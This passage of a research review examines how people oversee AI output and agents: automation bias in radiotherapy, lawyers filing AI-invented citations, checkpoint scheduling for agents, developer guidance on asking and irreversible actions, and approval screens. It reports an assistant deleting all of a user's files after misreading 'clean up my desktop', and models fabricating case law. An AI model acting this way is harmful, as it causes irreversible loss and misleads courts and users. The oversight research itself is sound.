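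The doctors didn't know which plans came from AI, so their choices don't show that they grew wary of it once patients were at stake. Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, quotes one of the researchers, Tom Purdie, who suggests that when the two plans were about equally good, doctors seemed to go back to the kind of treatment they had used before. The two phases also involved different patients. Still, the result is another reason to be careful with laboratory acceptance rates.

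Two later studies with real patients found no general preference for AI plans. In *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning*, Tsang, Tsui and colleagues (2024) followed 61 patients with brain tumours. The patients' doctors usually chose between two human-made plans and one AI plan, again without knowing the source of each. AI plans made up 34.5% of the plans offered and 36.1% of those chosen, about what random choice would produce.

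*Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, 2026) describes a Heidelberg workflow that automated the outlines as well as the beams, cutting average preparation time from 87 minutes to about nine. Doctors considered 19 of the 22 automated plans acceptable, but they chose the conventional plan for 11 patients and the automated one for four. They rated the two plans equal for six patients and rejected both for one. They mainly objected to an early step, in which the software had drawn smaller targets than the doctors did. In all three unacceptable plans, the target overlapped with an organ, which the planning model couldn't handle.

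Hiding the source of a plan is a good way to judge its quality, but reviewers can't show automation bias if they don't know that software made the plan. In everyday work, doctors do know. Neugebauer and colleagues note that doctors also often see only one plan, so they decide whether it is good enough rather than compare it with others. Doctors in the three studies accepted roughly nine in ten AI plans by that standard. They may well have been right to, but nobody had planted errors in the plans, so we can't tell what errors the doctors would have missed.

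### Planted errors in treatment plans

Two studies at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston planted errors in radiotherapy plans made by a tool called the Radiation Planning Assistant. The studies tested whether medical physicists, who check such plans before treatment, would find the errors. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), eight physicists each reviewed ten automated plans, five of which had serious errors such as treatment on the wrong side of the body. The physicists found 27 of the 40 errors (68%) when they reviewed the plans in their usual way.

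This looks poor for specialists doing a safety check, but AI may have little to do with it. Nealon and colleagues cite two earlier studies of physics review in general, in which reviewers caught 67% and 63% of errors. Physicists seem to miss about a third of errors whether a person or an AI made the plan.

Two weeks later, the same physicists reviewed ten more plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40 errors, or 88%. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because everyone used the checklist second. The physicists also found the checklist far too long. The researchers cut it to 18 items and randomly assigned trainees to work with or without it. Trainees with the short checklist caught 70% of the errors and those without it caught 53%, but that difference could be due to chance. The trainees did especially badly on plans in which the dose to the target didn't match the prescription.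 None of the trainees without a checklist found that error, compared with half of the physicists.

*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested an error like the one in the invoice plan. The user has to type in the dose and the margin, the few millimetres that the tool adds around the target to allow for movement. The rules required a margin of 4 to 6 mm, but the researchers entered 3 mm in four of the 20 plans. The tool then planned correctly for a target that was too small, so the plans met the dose requirements for that target but not for the correct one.

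Of the five physicists, two never commented on the margins and so missed all four margin errors. The other three found all four but, going by the published rates, also wrongly flagged about 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins. A reviewer who objects to 14 of 16 correct plans isn't much more useful than one who rejects every plan. Margins are hard to measure by hand because they are three-dimensional, and a second program draws them slightly differently.

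In half of the plans, the name of the target stated whether the margin was standard. The label made no difference, possibly because nobody expected to find that information in a name. The physicists were unreliable at catching mistyped margins but did much better with mistyped doses in the same plans, because a dose appears as a number that they can compare with the prescription. Court and colleagues put the catch rate for wrong doses at 80%, although their counts for the separate phases suggest slightly less. No physicist rejected a correct dose.

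### Invented court cases

Lawyers keep citing judgments that don't exist, even though they could check by looking them up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public list of court decisions in cases where someone relied on material made up by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions on the list in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026).

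One example is *UK and R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, which Britain's Upper Tribunal decided in November 2025. Charlotin records that a lawyer had cited one invented case and misrepresented four real ones, and that this led to a referral to the profession's regulator. Charlotin's list describes the use of AI as implied. Looking up the case names would have exposed only the invented one, and somebody had to read the judgments to catch the other four errors.

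The list can't show how often lawyers fail to check AI output, because it leaves out false citations that a lawyer removed before filing and those that no court noticed or wrote about. Charlotin says, in a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that it doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI. The 2,184 bad ones would be about 0.2% of a million such filings, but 22% of 10,000. The list has tripled in under ten months, which could reflect more use of AI, more careless use, or judges who have learned what to look for.

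UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which specialist legal AI research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. To measure how often lawyers catch such errors, researchers would have to give them answers with known errors and count how many reached the final document.

The legal cases fit one prediction from 2010, that training and instructions would not prevent automation bias. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court*, notes that the problem has continued despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. A lawyer who doesn't look up a citation is probably complacent in Parasuraman and Manzey's sense, because the lawyer never sees the contradictory evidence that a short search would turn up.

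### Consultants, auditors and office workers

Consultants showed a similar weakness in an experiment that did have a group without AI. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants. On one business problem, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. A short introduction to using the model did not prevent this. On a different set of tasks, which suited the model, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better work. A newer model might solve the problem GPT-4 got wrong, but the consultants had trouble recognizing which kind of task they had.

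Auditors can rely on AI too little. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's financial estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist, and so accepted more of the client's estimate. Under-reliance can therefore occur in the same field where a manager approves a payment run without reading it. It probably matters whether the AI's output creates work for the reviewer or saves it.

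The best-known evidence on ordinary office work is a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, which collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking about the task, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Workers described a shift from producing material to checking it and fitting it into their work. The survey relied on people's own accounts of how hard they thought and didn't measure whether the results were right. Less critical thinking may also be reasonable for some tasks, such as having AI format a list.

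### When professionals rely too little

Doctors also ignore good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomized trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, half of them with a language model to consult. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model would have done much better if they had copied its answers, although some may have lost points by asking it poor questions.

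Some evidence from real clinics also suggests that doctors don't copy AI output wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance, and the two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans showed no significant differences. Doctors were therefore probably not pasting in the chatbot's assessments. But average similarity doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

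The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. The combination lost most clearly on decision-making tasks and did better on creative ones. Adding AI improved results when the people were already better than the AI, but adding people to a better AI made results worse.

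Over-reliance can't explain that loss, because someone who always followed the better AI would have matched it. The people must have overruled it at the wrong times. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and current models beat people at many more tasks, so such losses should now be more common. Reviewing a plan is the same kind of decision task, and the crowd workers who made correct plans worse by editing them are a small example. However, an average over all cases can obscure the value of catching rare, expensive mistakes. A reviewer who makes a hundred good plans slightly worse might still be worth having if they stop one mistaken payment.

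### From one recommendation to a chain of steps

A doctor can compare a single suggested diagnosis with the patient's symptoms. But in a plan with many steps, later steps depend on earlier ones, so an early error can make the later steps look right. The wrong margins made the doses look right, and the wrong meaning of "overdue" did the same for the payments.

This limits how much repeated checking can achieve. Suppose a reviewer has a 40% chance of catching an error on each look, about the rate at which the screening readers found cancers that the AI had missed. Three independent looks would catch 78% of errors (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). But if the second and third looks only check whether later steps follow from the first, the rate stays near 40%. Separate checks work better when people bring different information. Nealon and colleagues cite a study in which physics review alone caught 63% of errors,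 and adding checks by doctors, therapists and a measuring device raised that to 97%.

Correcting an early step by hand doesn't fully remove the dependence on AI. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues studied patients with bladder cancer whose doctors corrected outlines drawn by AI. The accuracy of the corrected outlines depended strongly on the accuracy of the originals, and the researchers warn that the remaining errors may affect treatment. Some of this dependence could be due to difficult anatomy, which would be harder for both the software and the doctors to outline.

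People can also get an early step right and still approve the wrong action. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw a wrong AI estimate while they classified a breast image and then decided on the patient's care. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed the patient's care to follow the AI. They classified the image wrongly but chose the right care in only 4.3% of evaluations.

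Longer plans are probably harder to review. People defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. But a long plan also has more places where a mistake could show, such as a total that looks too high. None of the experiments in medicine varied the number of dependent steps, so the size of the effect for agents' plans is unknown.

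Who approves which step seems to matter. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, by Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, describes an earlier test of the Radiation Planning Assistant in which reviewers caught most errors at several key steps. But at one step, the people who approved the outlines had no training in judging them and caught none of the errors. A finance manager who has to approve a database search is in much the same position.

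## When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will finish a ten-step task without an error only about 60% of the time, because 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60. At 99% per step it will do so 90% of the time, and at 90% per step, 35%. Longer tasks need more reliable steps, since even at 99% per step an agent gets through thirty steps without an error only 74% of the time.

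These figures assume that each step fails independently and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents often notice that a command has failed and try again, so they can do better than this. Errors also tend to come in groups, because an agent that has misunderstood the request may get several steps wrong for the same reason. In the invoice run, the agent could carry out all six steps as planned and still pay the wrong suppliers.

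A person can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes by setting checkpoints partway through the work, where the agent stops until the person decides whether it may go on. Each checkpoint takes some of the person's time, but a late check can mean redoing a lot of work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where to put the checkpoints so that the whole task takes as little time as possible.

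### What people do when an agent goes wrong

The researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and cooking in the video game Overcooked. In four of the five tasks, people checked the work only at the end, and nearly always in the same way. They compared the final screen with what they had wanted (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake (diagnosis). Then they told the agent how to fix it (correction) and waited while it repeated that step and everything after it (redo).

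Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One complained that the agent had wasted its time on something far from the original request, when stopping earlier would have let them clarify it. But they didn't want to check everything either, and one said of doing so, "I'd rather do it myself".

### How the model places the checks

Zhou and colleagues built a model based on this cycle. After each step, either the agent carries on or the person checks. Each step has a known probability of being right. Once a step goes wrong, everything after it counts as wrong until someone corrects the mistake.

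Suppose the person has confirmed the work up to step i and will next check it after step j. The expected time from then until the whole task is correct is, in slightly simplified notation:

T(i, j) = C(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D(i+1 to m) + F(m) + R(m to j) + V(m − 1)]

- C(j) is the time the person needs to confirm the work at step j, whatever they find.
- P(no error) is the chance that every step from i+1 to j is right, which is the product of their reliabilities. In that case the person only has to get from step j to the end, and V(j) is the expected time for that with the best possible schedule.
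- The sum covers the runs that contain an error. P(first error at m) is the chance that the steps before m are right and step m is wrong.
- D is the time to inspect the steps one by one from the last check up to the mistake, F is the time to tell the agent how to fix it, and R is the time the agent takes to redo step m and the rest up to j.
- V(m − 1) is the expected time from the last step that the person knows to be right. It is there because the repeated steps can fail again.

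The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. The researchers also drop F, which doesn't affect the best schedule because someone has to explain the fix no matter when they find the error.

They find the best schedule with dynamic programming, which solves the smallest version of a problem first and builds on the answer. The method starts near the end of the task, where the only choice is the final check, and works backwards. At each earlier step, it compares the possible places for the next check, using the results already calculated for the steps after that check. A 16-step task with a compulsory final check has 32,768 possible schedules, but the method evaluates only 136 pairs of a starting point and a next check.

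### A four-step example

Suppose an agent has four steps to do and gets each one right 90% of the time. A check takes one minute, inspecting a step takes one minute, and redoing a step takes three. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the agent makes no further errors when it redoes steps after a correction.

With a single check at the end, the possible errors cost this much:

| First error | Chance | Inspecting | Redoing | Average cost |
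|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 10% | 1 minute | 12 minutes | 1.30 minutes |
| Step 2 | 9% | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 0.99 minutes |
| Step 3 | 8.1% | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 0.73 minutes |
| Step 4 | 7.3% | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.51 minutes |

The average costs add up to 3.53 minutes, and the check itself brings the total to 4.53.

With checks after steps two and four, an error in the first step of each half takes one minute to inspect and six to redo, and an error in the second takes two minutes to inspect and three to redo. Each half then takes 1 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.09 × 5 = 2.15 minutes, or 4.30 for the whole task. The extra check saves about 14 seconds.

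Dynamic programming finds the same schedule by working backward from the last step. After step three, only the final check remains, at 1.40 minutes. After step two, checking the two remaining steps together (2.15 minutes) is faster than checking them separately (2.80). After step one, it is also best to wait until the end, at 3.21 minutes. From the start, the total is 4.61 minutes if the first check comes after step one, 4.30 after step two, 4.61 after step three and 4.53 after step four. The best schedule therefore has checks after steps two and four.

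A more reliable agent reverses the result:

| Reliability per step | One final check | Checks after steps two and four | Checks after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.53 minutes | 4.30 minutes | 5.60 minutes |
| 99% | 1.40 minutes | 2.24 minutes | 4.16 minutes |

At 99% reliability, errors are so rare that the second check takes much more time than it saves. The two schedules take the same time at about 92%. In the full model, repeated steps can fail again, which raises the times at 90% to 5.78 minutes for a single check and 5.07 minutes for the best schedule. That schedule again puts the first check after step two.

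Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated 16-step image-editing task. When each step was right 70% of the time or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly once reliability passed 80%, and at 99% only the final check was left. If one stretch of the task was less reliable than the rest, the best schedule put more of the checks there. Checks were further apart when each one took longer. They were also further apart when diagnosing errors or redoing steps was quicker, because an error found late then takes less time to fix.

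### A test with 48 people

The researchers then compared the calculated schedule with a single final check. They recruited 48 people from a university community, most of whom used language models weekly or daily. Everyone supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played Overcooked, once with each type of schedule. The researchers set the agent's speed and mistakes in advance. In the shopping task, for example, it failed to replace an item that was out of stock.

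With the calculated schedule, tasks took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, a reduction of 13.54%. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. 77% disagreed that the extra checks had disrupted the task.

Nearly all the benefit of intermediate checks came when the error was near the start. The checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people had fewer steps to review.

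The design probably favoured the intermediate checks, because every run in the main comparison contained an error. About a third of runs would have had no error at the step reliabilities the researchers used to calculate the schedules, and an extra check in those runs would only have taken up time. Each person also did one error-free run, so that they couldn't count on finding a mistake, but the comparison excluded it.

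It is less clear that intermediate checks saved people any of their own working time. On average, the agent's work took 78% of the total time, and people's checking and diagnosing took 22%. Intermediate checks increased the time spent checking, but reduced diagnosis by 17% and redoing by 22%. Participants in the 15-minute study had nothing else to do while the agent worked. A finance manager answering emails in the meantime might prefer one interruption to three, even if the agent finished later.

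The preference for intermediate checks may not apply to every task. Participants wanted more checks on important tasks and fewer on ones that seemed easy, such as shopping. But the agent was least reliable per step at shopping, so a schedule based on its error rate would include shopping checks that people thought unnecessary.

The experiment doesn't show that the exact position of the checks matters much. In a simulation, the calculated schedule took only slightly less time than the best of a set of schedules that placed checks at random. A company that got the number of checks about right could probably spread them evenly and do nearly as well.

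The success rates the researchers had in mind, often 30% to 60% on whole tasks, come from models several generations old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Current agents are much more reliable on short tasks like these, and by the same formula they would often need only a final check. There would then have to be a reason other than saving time for them to stop more often.

### If the reviewer misses the error

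The formula assumes that a person who checks the work notices any error in it, but participants in the researchers' own small study failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. In three of these, they could tell that something had gone wrong in Overcooked but couldn't find the original mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later. Studies that measured catch rates directly found many more misses.

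Suppose the reviewer in the four-step example notices only 40% of errors, roughly the share of silent defects that people fixed in finished code. At 90% reliability, the single final check now takes 2.41 minutes on average and the two checks take 2.92, but the shorter time doesn't show that the single check is better. Both times have fallen only because the reviewer does less repair work, and a reviewer who noticed no errors would have the shortest time, one minute.

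About a fifth of the runs now end with an undetected error under either schedule. Splitting the review in two doesn't help, because the reviewer still looks at each step only once. If the final check covered all four steps, with a fresh 40% chance of noticing an earlier mistake, the share of runs ending with an undetected error would fall from 21% to 17%. This would take about a minute longer than the single check, so it would be worth it only if an undetected error took more than about 27 minutes to fix. A second look at the same material is rarely that fresh, and with many more checks the reviewer would probably start approving steps out of habit.

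A poor reviewer can also distort the schedule of checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate of each step's reliability and updating it as the agent succeeds or fails. For example, if the starting estimate carries as much weight as nine successes and one failure, the reliability is 90%. After ten more approvals it rises to 19 out of 20, or 95%, and the agent will stop for fewer checks. But if the reviewer approved those ten steps without reading them, the increase isn't based on evidence, and a reviewer who accepts everything will soon have an agent that hardly ever stops.

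### When right and wrong aren't clear

The model also works only if every result is clearly right or wrong. In the hotel task, an agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost a little more but had better transport nearby, and participants couldn't easily say whether this was a mistake. Much office work is like this. For example, two managers could disagree about whether a summary leaves out something important without either being wrong.

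The invoice run has a definite right answer, but a reviewer checking after step 1 would catch the wrong due dates only if they knew the suppliers' payment terms. A finance manager who doesn't know them would spend a minute on the check and catch nothing, whichever step it followed.

### Steps that nobody can undo

The formula assumes that only time matters and that the agent can always redo a step. Neither assumption holds for a bank transfer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that errors can cost money, cause embarrassment or be impossible to reverse, but they leave required checks before high-stakes actions to future work.

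Such a check would change the example if step four were the payment. If the agent is right 99% of the time at each step, one check at the end is best when only time matters. But the money has already been sent by then, and there is about a 3% chance that at least one of the first three steps was wrong.

A check just before the payment can be worthwhile even if the reviewer misses most errors and the agent rarely makes them. The check takes one extra minute. If the reviewer notices every error, it saves time on average when a wrong payment would take more than about 34 minutes to sort out, since 3% of 34 minutes is about one minute. If they notice 40% of errors, the threshold is about 84 minutes. These figures leave out the time spent finding the mistake and redoing the steps, which is needed whether or not the money has gone. Asking a supplier to return money could easily take an hour and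 a half of calls and emails, and the supplier may refuse.

But it won't help with an error the reviewer can't recognize, however large the payment is. Either someone who knows the terms has to do the check, or the agent has to ask what "overdue" means before it starts.

### When a question is worth the interruption

To answer a question of this kind, a person only has to say what they want, whereas a check requires them to find any mistakes. In the spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues, people answered most of the questions an agent asked before planning, so they seem willing to answer when the questions come at the start.

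The question still has to be worth the interruption. Zhou and colleagues credit the computer scientist Eric Horvitz with an earlier account of such decisions based on expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Horvitz used it to decide whether a program should start a service for the user, which may help or annoy them depending on whether the program has guessed correctly what they want.

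An agent should ask if the chance that its guess is wrong, multiplied by the trouble a wrong guess would cause, is greater than the trouble of asking. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that "overdue" means more than thirty days after the printed date, and that a question takes up two minutes of the manager's time, including the time to get back to work. If the agent is only drafting a list that would take ten minutes to correct, guessing wastes an average of one minute, so it should go ahead. If it is about to pay the suppliers and a mistake would take an hour to sort out, guessing wastes an average of six minutes, so it should ask. To act without asking, it would need to be at least 80% sure in the first case and about 97% sure in the second.

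The time lost to a question also depends on when the agent asks it. A question that takes two minutes to answer at a quiet moment may take ten in the middle of a meeting, and an agent that asks at six in the evening may have to wait until morning for an answer. Asking several questions together at the start usually takes less time than spreading them over a day, although the agent can't ask about problems it hasn't met yet.

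Horvitz's models deal with one decision at a time, which the researchers argue isn't enough for a long task where each step depends on earlier ones. A wrong guess about "overdue" becomes harder to fix as the agent works. Before step 1, the manager can correct it in a sentence. After step 4, the agent has to draft the payments again, and after step 5, the company has to ask for its money back. An expected-utility calculation can allow for this only if the loss it assigns to a wrong guess includes all the later work that relies on that guess.

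A harder problem is that the agent has to detect when it is guessing. The invoice plan went wrong because the agent used one meaning of "overdue" and apparently never checked for another. An agent that treats its interpretation as certain will calculate that a question isn't worth even two seconds.

### What developers tell their models

In practice, nobody tells an agent exactly how bad and how likely the outcomes of each decision are. Its behaviour comes mostly from training, and the largest developers publish documents describing how they want their agents to behave.

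The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists misunderstanding the task as a source of harm. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, OpenAI wants its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". They should also take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

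OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarize two principles for agents that the company added to its Model Spec in September 2025. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly, much as a consultant works to a contract. The scope covers permitted actions, intermediate goals and costs. The agent should also minimize irreversible actions, disclose them, and choose a reversible method where it can. OpenAI's summaries of its December 2025 and August 2026 updates to the Model Spec don't mention changes to these principles, though the August update removed some guidance written for older models.

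The advice on questions is weaker than the advice on scope. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the spec told models to state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, but only as a guideline. Guidelines have the lowest authority of any instruction in OpenAI's system, and a model may set one aside because of context, even without being told to. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. An agent could therefore choose its own definition of "overdue" and still follow the guidance, as long as it was careful about the payments.

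Anthropic has a similar document, *Claude's Constitution*, which it also uses in training its Claude models. In it, Askell and Carlsmith say the model should look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too free, and ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". They also list checking in or asking more questions than necessary on simple agent tasks among the behaviours that make the model annoying and less useful.

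Askell and Carlsmith want the model to raise its concerns before starting a task, just as a surgeon with doubts about an operation should decline to perform it rather than stop halfway. Half-finished work can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. In the invoice run, an agent that stopped because of doubts after paying 20 of 40 suppliers would leave the company with confusing accounts. Raising those doubts before step 5 would have been much more useful.

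For actions that can't be undone, they go further than an expected-time calculation would. The model should give proper weight to how much worse an unrecoverable situation is than a bad but recoverable one, and it should be willing to accept a worse average result in return for less variation, especially when a situation is new or unclear. They summarize this as "If in doubt, don't". In the four-step example at 99% reliability, an agent that followed this advice might stop before the payment to avoid a rare large loss, even if the check took slightly more time than it saved on average.

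Both companies want roughly the same thing from an agent that is about to pay an invoice. The main difference is that OpenAI starts from what the user has agreed to, while Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement of what the user would want. An agreed scope is easier to check afterwards, because people can compare it with what the agent did. But a manager who approves "submit the payments" has agreed to every payment in the plan, including the ones that aren't due. An agent using its own judgement might catch those payments if it has some reason to doubt its list.

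Neither document sets a threshold for how uncertain a model must be before it asks. Words such as "appropriate", "genuine" and "necessary" leave that to the model's judgment. A fixed threshold would hardly work for every task, because the right level depends on how serious a mistake would be. But without one, two models trained on the same guidance could stop at quite different points, and a user can't predict from the text which one will ask.

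### Do models follow the guidance?

In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested the company's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. An AI grader scored each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or a 7 counted as compliant. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also had the highest compliance rate, although people had checked the scoring instructions against responses they had labelled themselves.

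These figures don't measure how often an agent asks before it does something irreversible. The conversations were text only, so a model that asked good questions in them could still send payments without asking. OpenAI measures behaviour in agent settings with separate internal tests. Guo and Wolfe also caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases come up.

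Anthropic says that its models may not always match its document and that it will report the differences, for example in the system cards it publishes with new models. Neither company seems to have released figures for how often its agents stop when they should, or how often they interrupt people unnecessarily. Without such figures, an accounts department that wants a person to approve every payment run should set up the payment system to require approval, so that the check doesn't depend on the agent asking.

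## Which ways of presenting a plan help people judge it?

Requiring approval helps only if the person can judge what they are approving. The best evidence that a display helps people catch more errors is for screens that show the user's original instruction and the agent's earlier steps next to the action awaiting approval. Editable plans and step-by-step displays have mainly given people more control, a better understanding of the work or more trust in it, but their effect on errors is small, uncertain or unmeasured.

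### What approval screens show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveys 59 academic papers and 21 agent products, as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products ask people to approve actions during a run. The survey sorts the approval screens by the information they give. The last column of the table applies each type to the invoice run.

| What the screen shows | Where the survey found it | What the finance manager would see |
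|---|---|---|
| Only a request for permission | ChatGPT's custom actions, the general-purpose agent Manus | A question about whether to allow the action |
| The raw command | Claude Code's default prompt | The search of the accounting system, with its date filter, in code |
| The command and an explanation of its risk | Google's Gemini CLI, when the agent wants wider permissions | A warning that the company may not get the money back |
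| A file difference (the old and new versions compared) | Claude Code's file edits, the coding agent Devin | The lines the agent has added to the payment file |
| An abstract plan | Devin, the research system ACE | The six steps |
| A summary that opens to show more detail | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | The six steps, with the search and the payments underneath |

The raw command contains the flaw, but a manager who can't read code won't find it. The abstract plan is readable but leaves out the date filter. A file difference shows exactly whom the company is about to pay and how much, so the manager can spot a wrong amount, but it doesn't show an invoice that the agent left off the list. The risk warning is also true of correct payments, so it gives the manager a reason to be careful but nothing to check. Opening the summary would reveal the date filter, but few people are likely to open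 a step that only reads data.

The researchers consider the expandable summary the most informative type, but they compared product documentation and published designs and did not test how well people judge actions with each screen. They also found that plans and file differences appear with the less common kinds of approval.

Screens also differ in how they let people respond. Many offer only yes or no, sometimes with an option to remember the choice. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person change the details of an action before approving it, and Devin accepts comments on a plan. A manager who notices that the date filter is wrong would want to correct it without cancelling the whole payment run.

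### Writing the plan together

Co-planning gives people more ways to answer. In Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research system with an editable plan, it works like this:

1. The person types a request. If the lead agent finds the request unclear, it asks a question.
2. The lead agent writes a plan in ordinary sentences and assigns each step to a helper agent, such as one that browses the web or one that writes code.
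3. The person can edit the steps, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan. The lead agent then revises the plan and shows it again.
4. Work on the steps starts only when the person accepts the plan.
5. During the run, the person can pause the agent or take over its browser. The lead agent can also hand a step to the person, but its instructions are to let the helpers try first.
6. If the lead agent decides that the plan no longer works, it writes a new one, which the person has to approve.

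The first step probably wouldn't help with the invoices. "Pay the overdue invoices" sounds clear, so the agent would have no reason to ask what "overdue" means.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more flexible arrangement for scientists, built into a document editor. A researcher highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent proposes several plans. The researcher picks one and can edit it like any other bulleted list. A switch on each step assigns it to the agent or to the researcher. If later steps no longer make sense after an edit, the agent replaces them.

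The researcher can run the whole plan or one step at a time, and the agent always stops at steps the researcher has kept for themselves. The researcher can also correct a step's results, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a search, and rerun the later steps with the corrected list. The plan can therefore change at any point, and the researcher decides who does what. In Magentic-UI, by contrast, the agent assigns the steps, and people who asked for changes during a run had mixed success.

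A finance manager using Cocoa's method could give step 1 of the invoice plan to someone who knows the suppliers, but would first have to realize that finding overdue invoices involves a decision as well as a search.

### What people did with editable plans

*Magentic-UI* reports a study of 12 people, apparently the same ones who did the aquarium task for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. They rated the system 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. Nine found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently. At least seven edited a plan before it ran, usually to add a preference of their own. Five complained that the plans were wordy or put several ideas into one step. Three were disappointed that the agent hadn't included their changes, and three found it excessive having to approve a new plan they had just asked for.

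The paper's accuracy figures come from a separate test without people, in which a language model played the user on 162 research questions. When the simulated user had a human-written method for solving each question, the success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. However, in 18% of the tasks the simulated user gave the final answer itself because the agent hadn't produced one, which could account for most of the gain. The test shows that a helper who knows how to do the task is useful, but not that a real person would notice a flaw in the plan.

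Feng and colleagues tested Cocoa with 16 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Each used Cocoa for one open question from their own projects and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent for another.

| Measure | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of steering the agent (median, out of 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Ease of use (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 4 |
| Usefulness (median, out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
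| Share of the session spent inspecting results | 54.1% | 33.6% |
| Share of the session spent changing results or doing steps themselves | 3.1% | 15.2% |

The differences in ease of use and usefulness were not significant. With Cocoa, participants completed 86 steps, edited 28 of them and reassigned 15, so they left most of the agent's proposals as they were.

Feng and colleagues see the fall in inspection time as a move from passive reading to active work, but it could also mean that people checked less. The questions had no known right answers, so the study can't show whether Cocoa helped anyone find an error. The comparison with a chat window also can't separate the benefit of having an editable plan from the benefit of being able to change it during the work.

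Most participants in the laboratory gave every step to the agent, partly because they were short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week and kept more of the work for themselves, mostly strategic decisions, close reading and the project's main ideas. This suggests that people need some experience with an agent, and a real stake in the result, before they divide the work sensibly.

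### Inspecting a spreadsheet one step at a time

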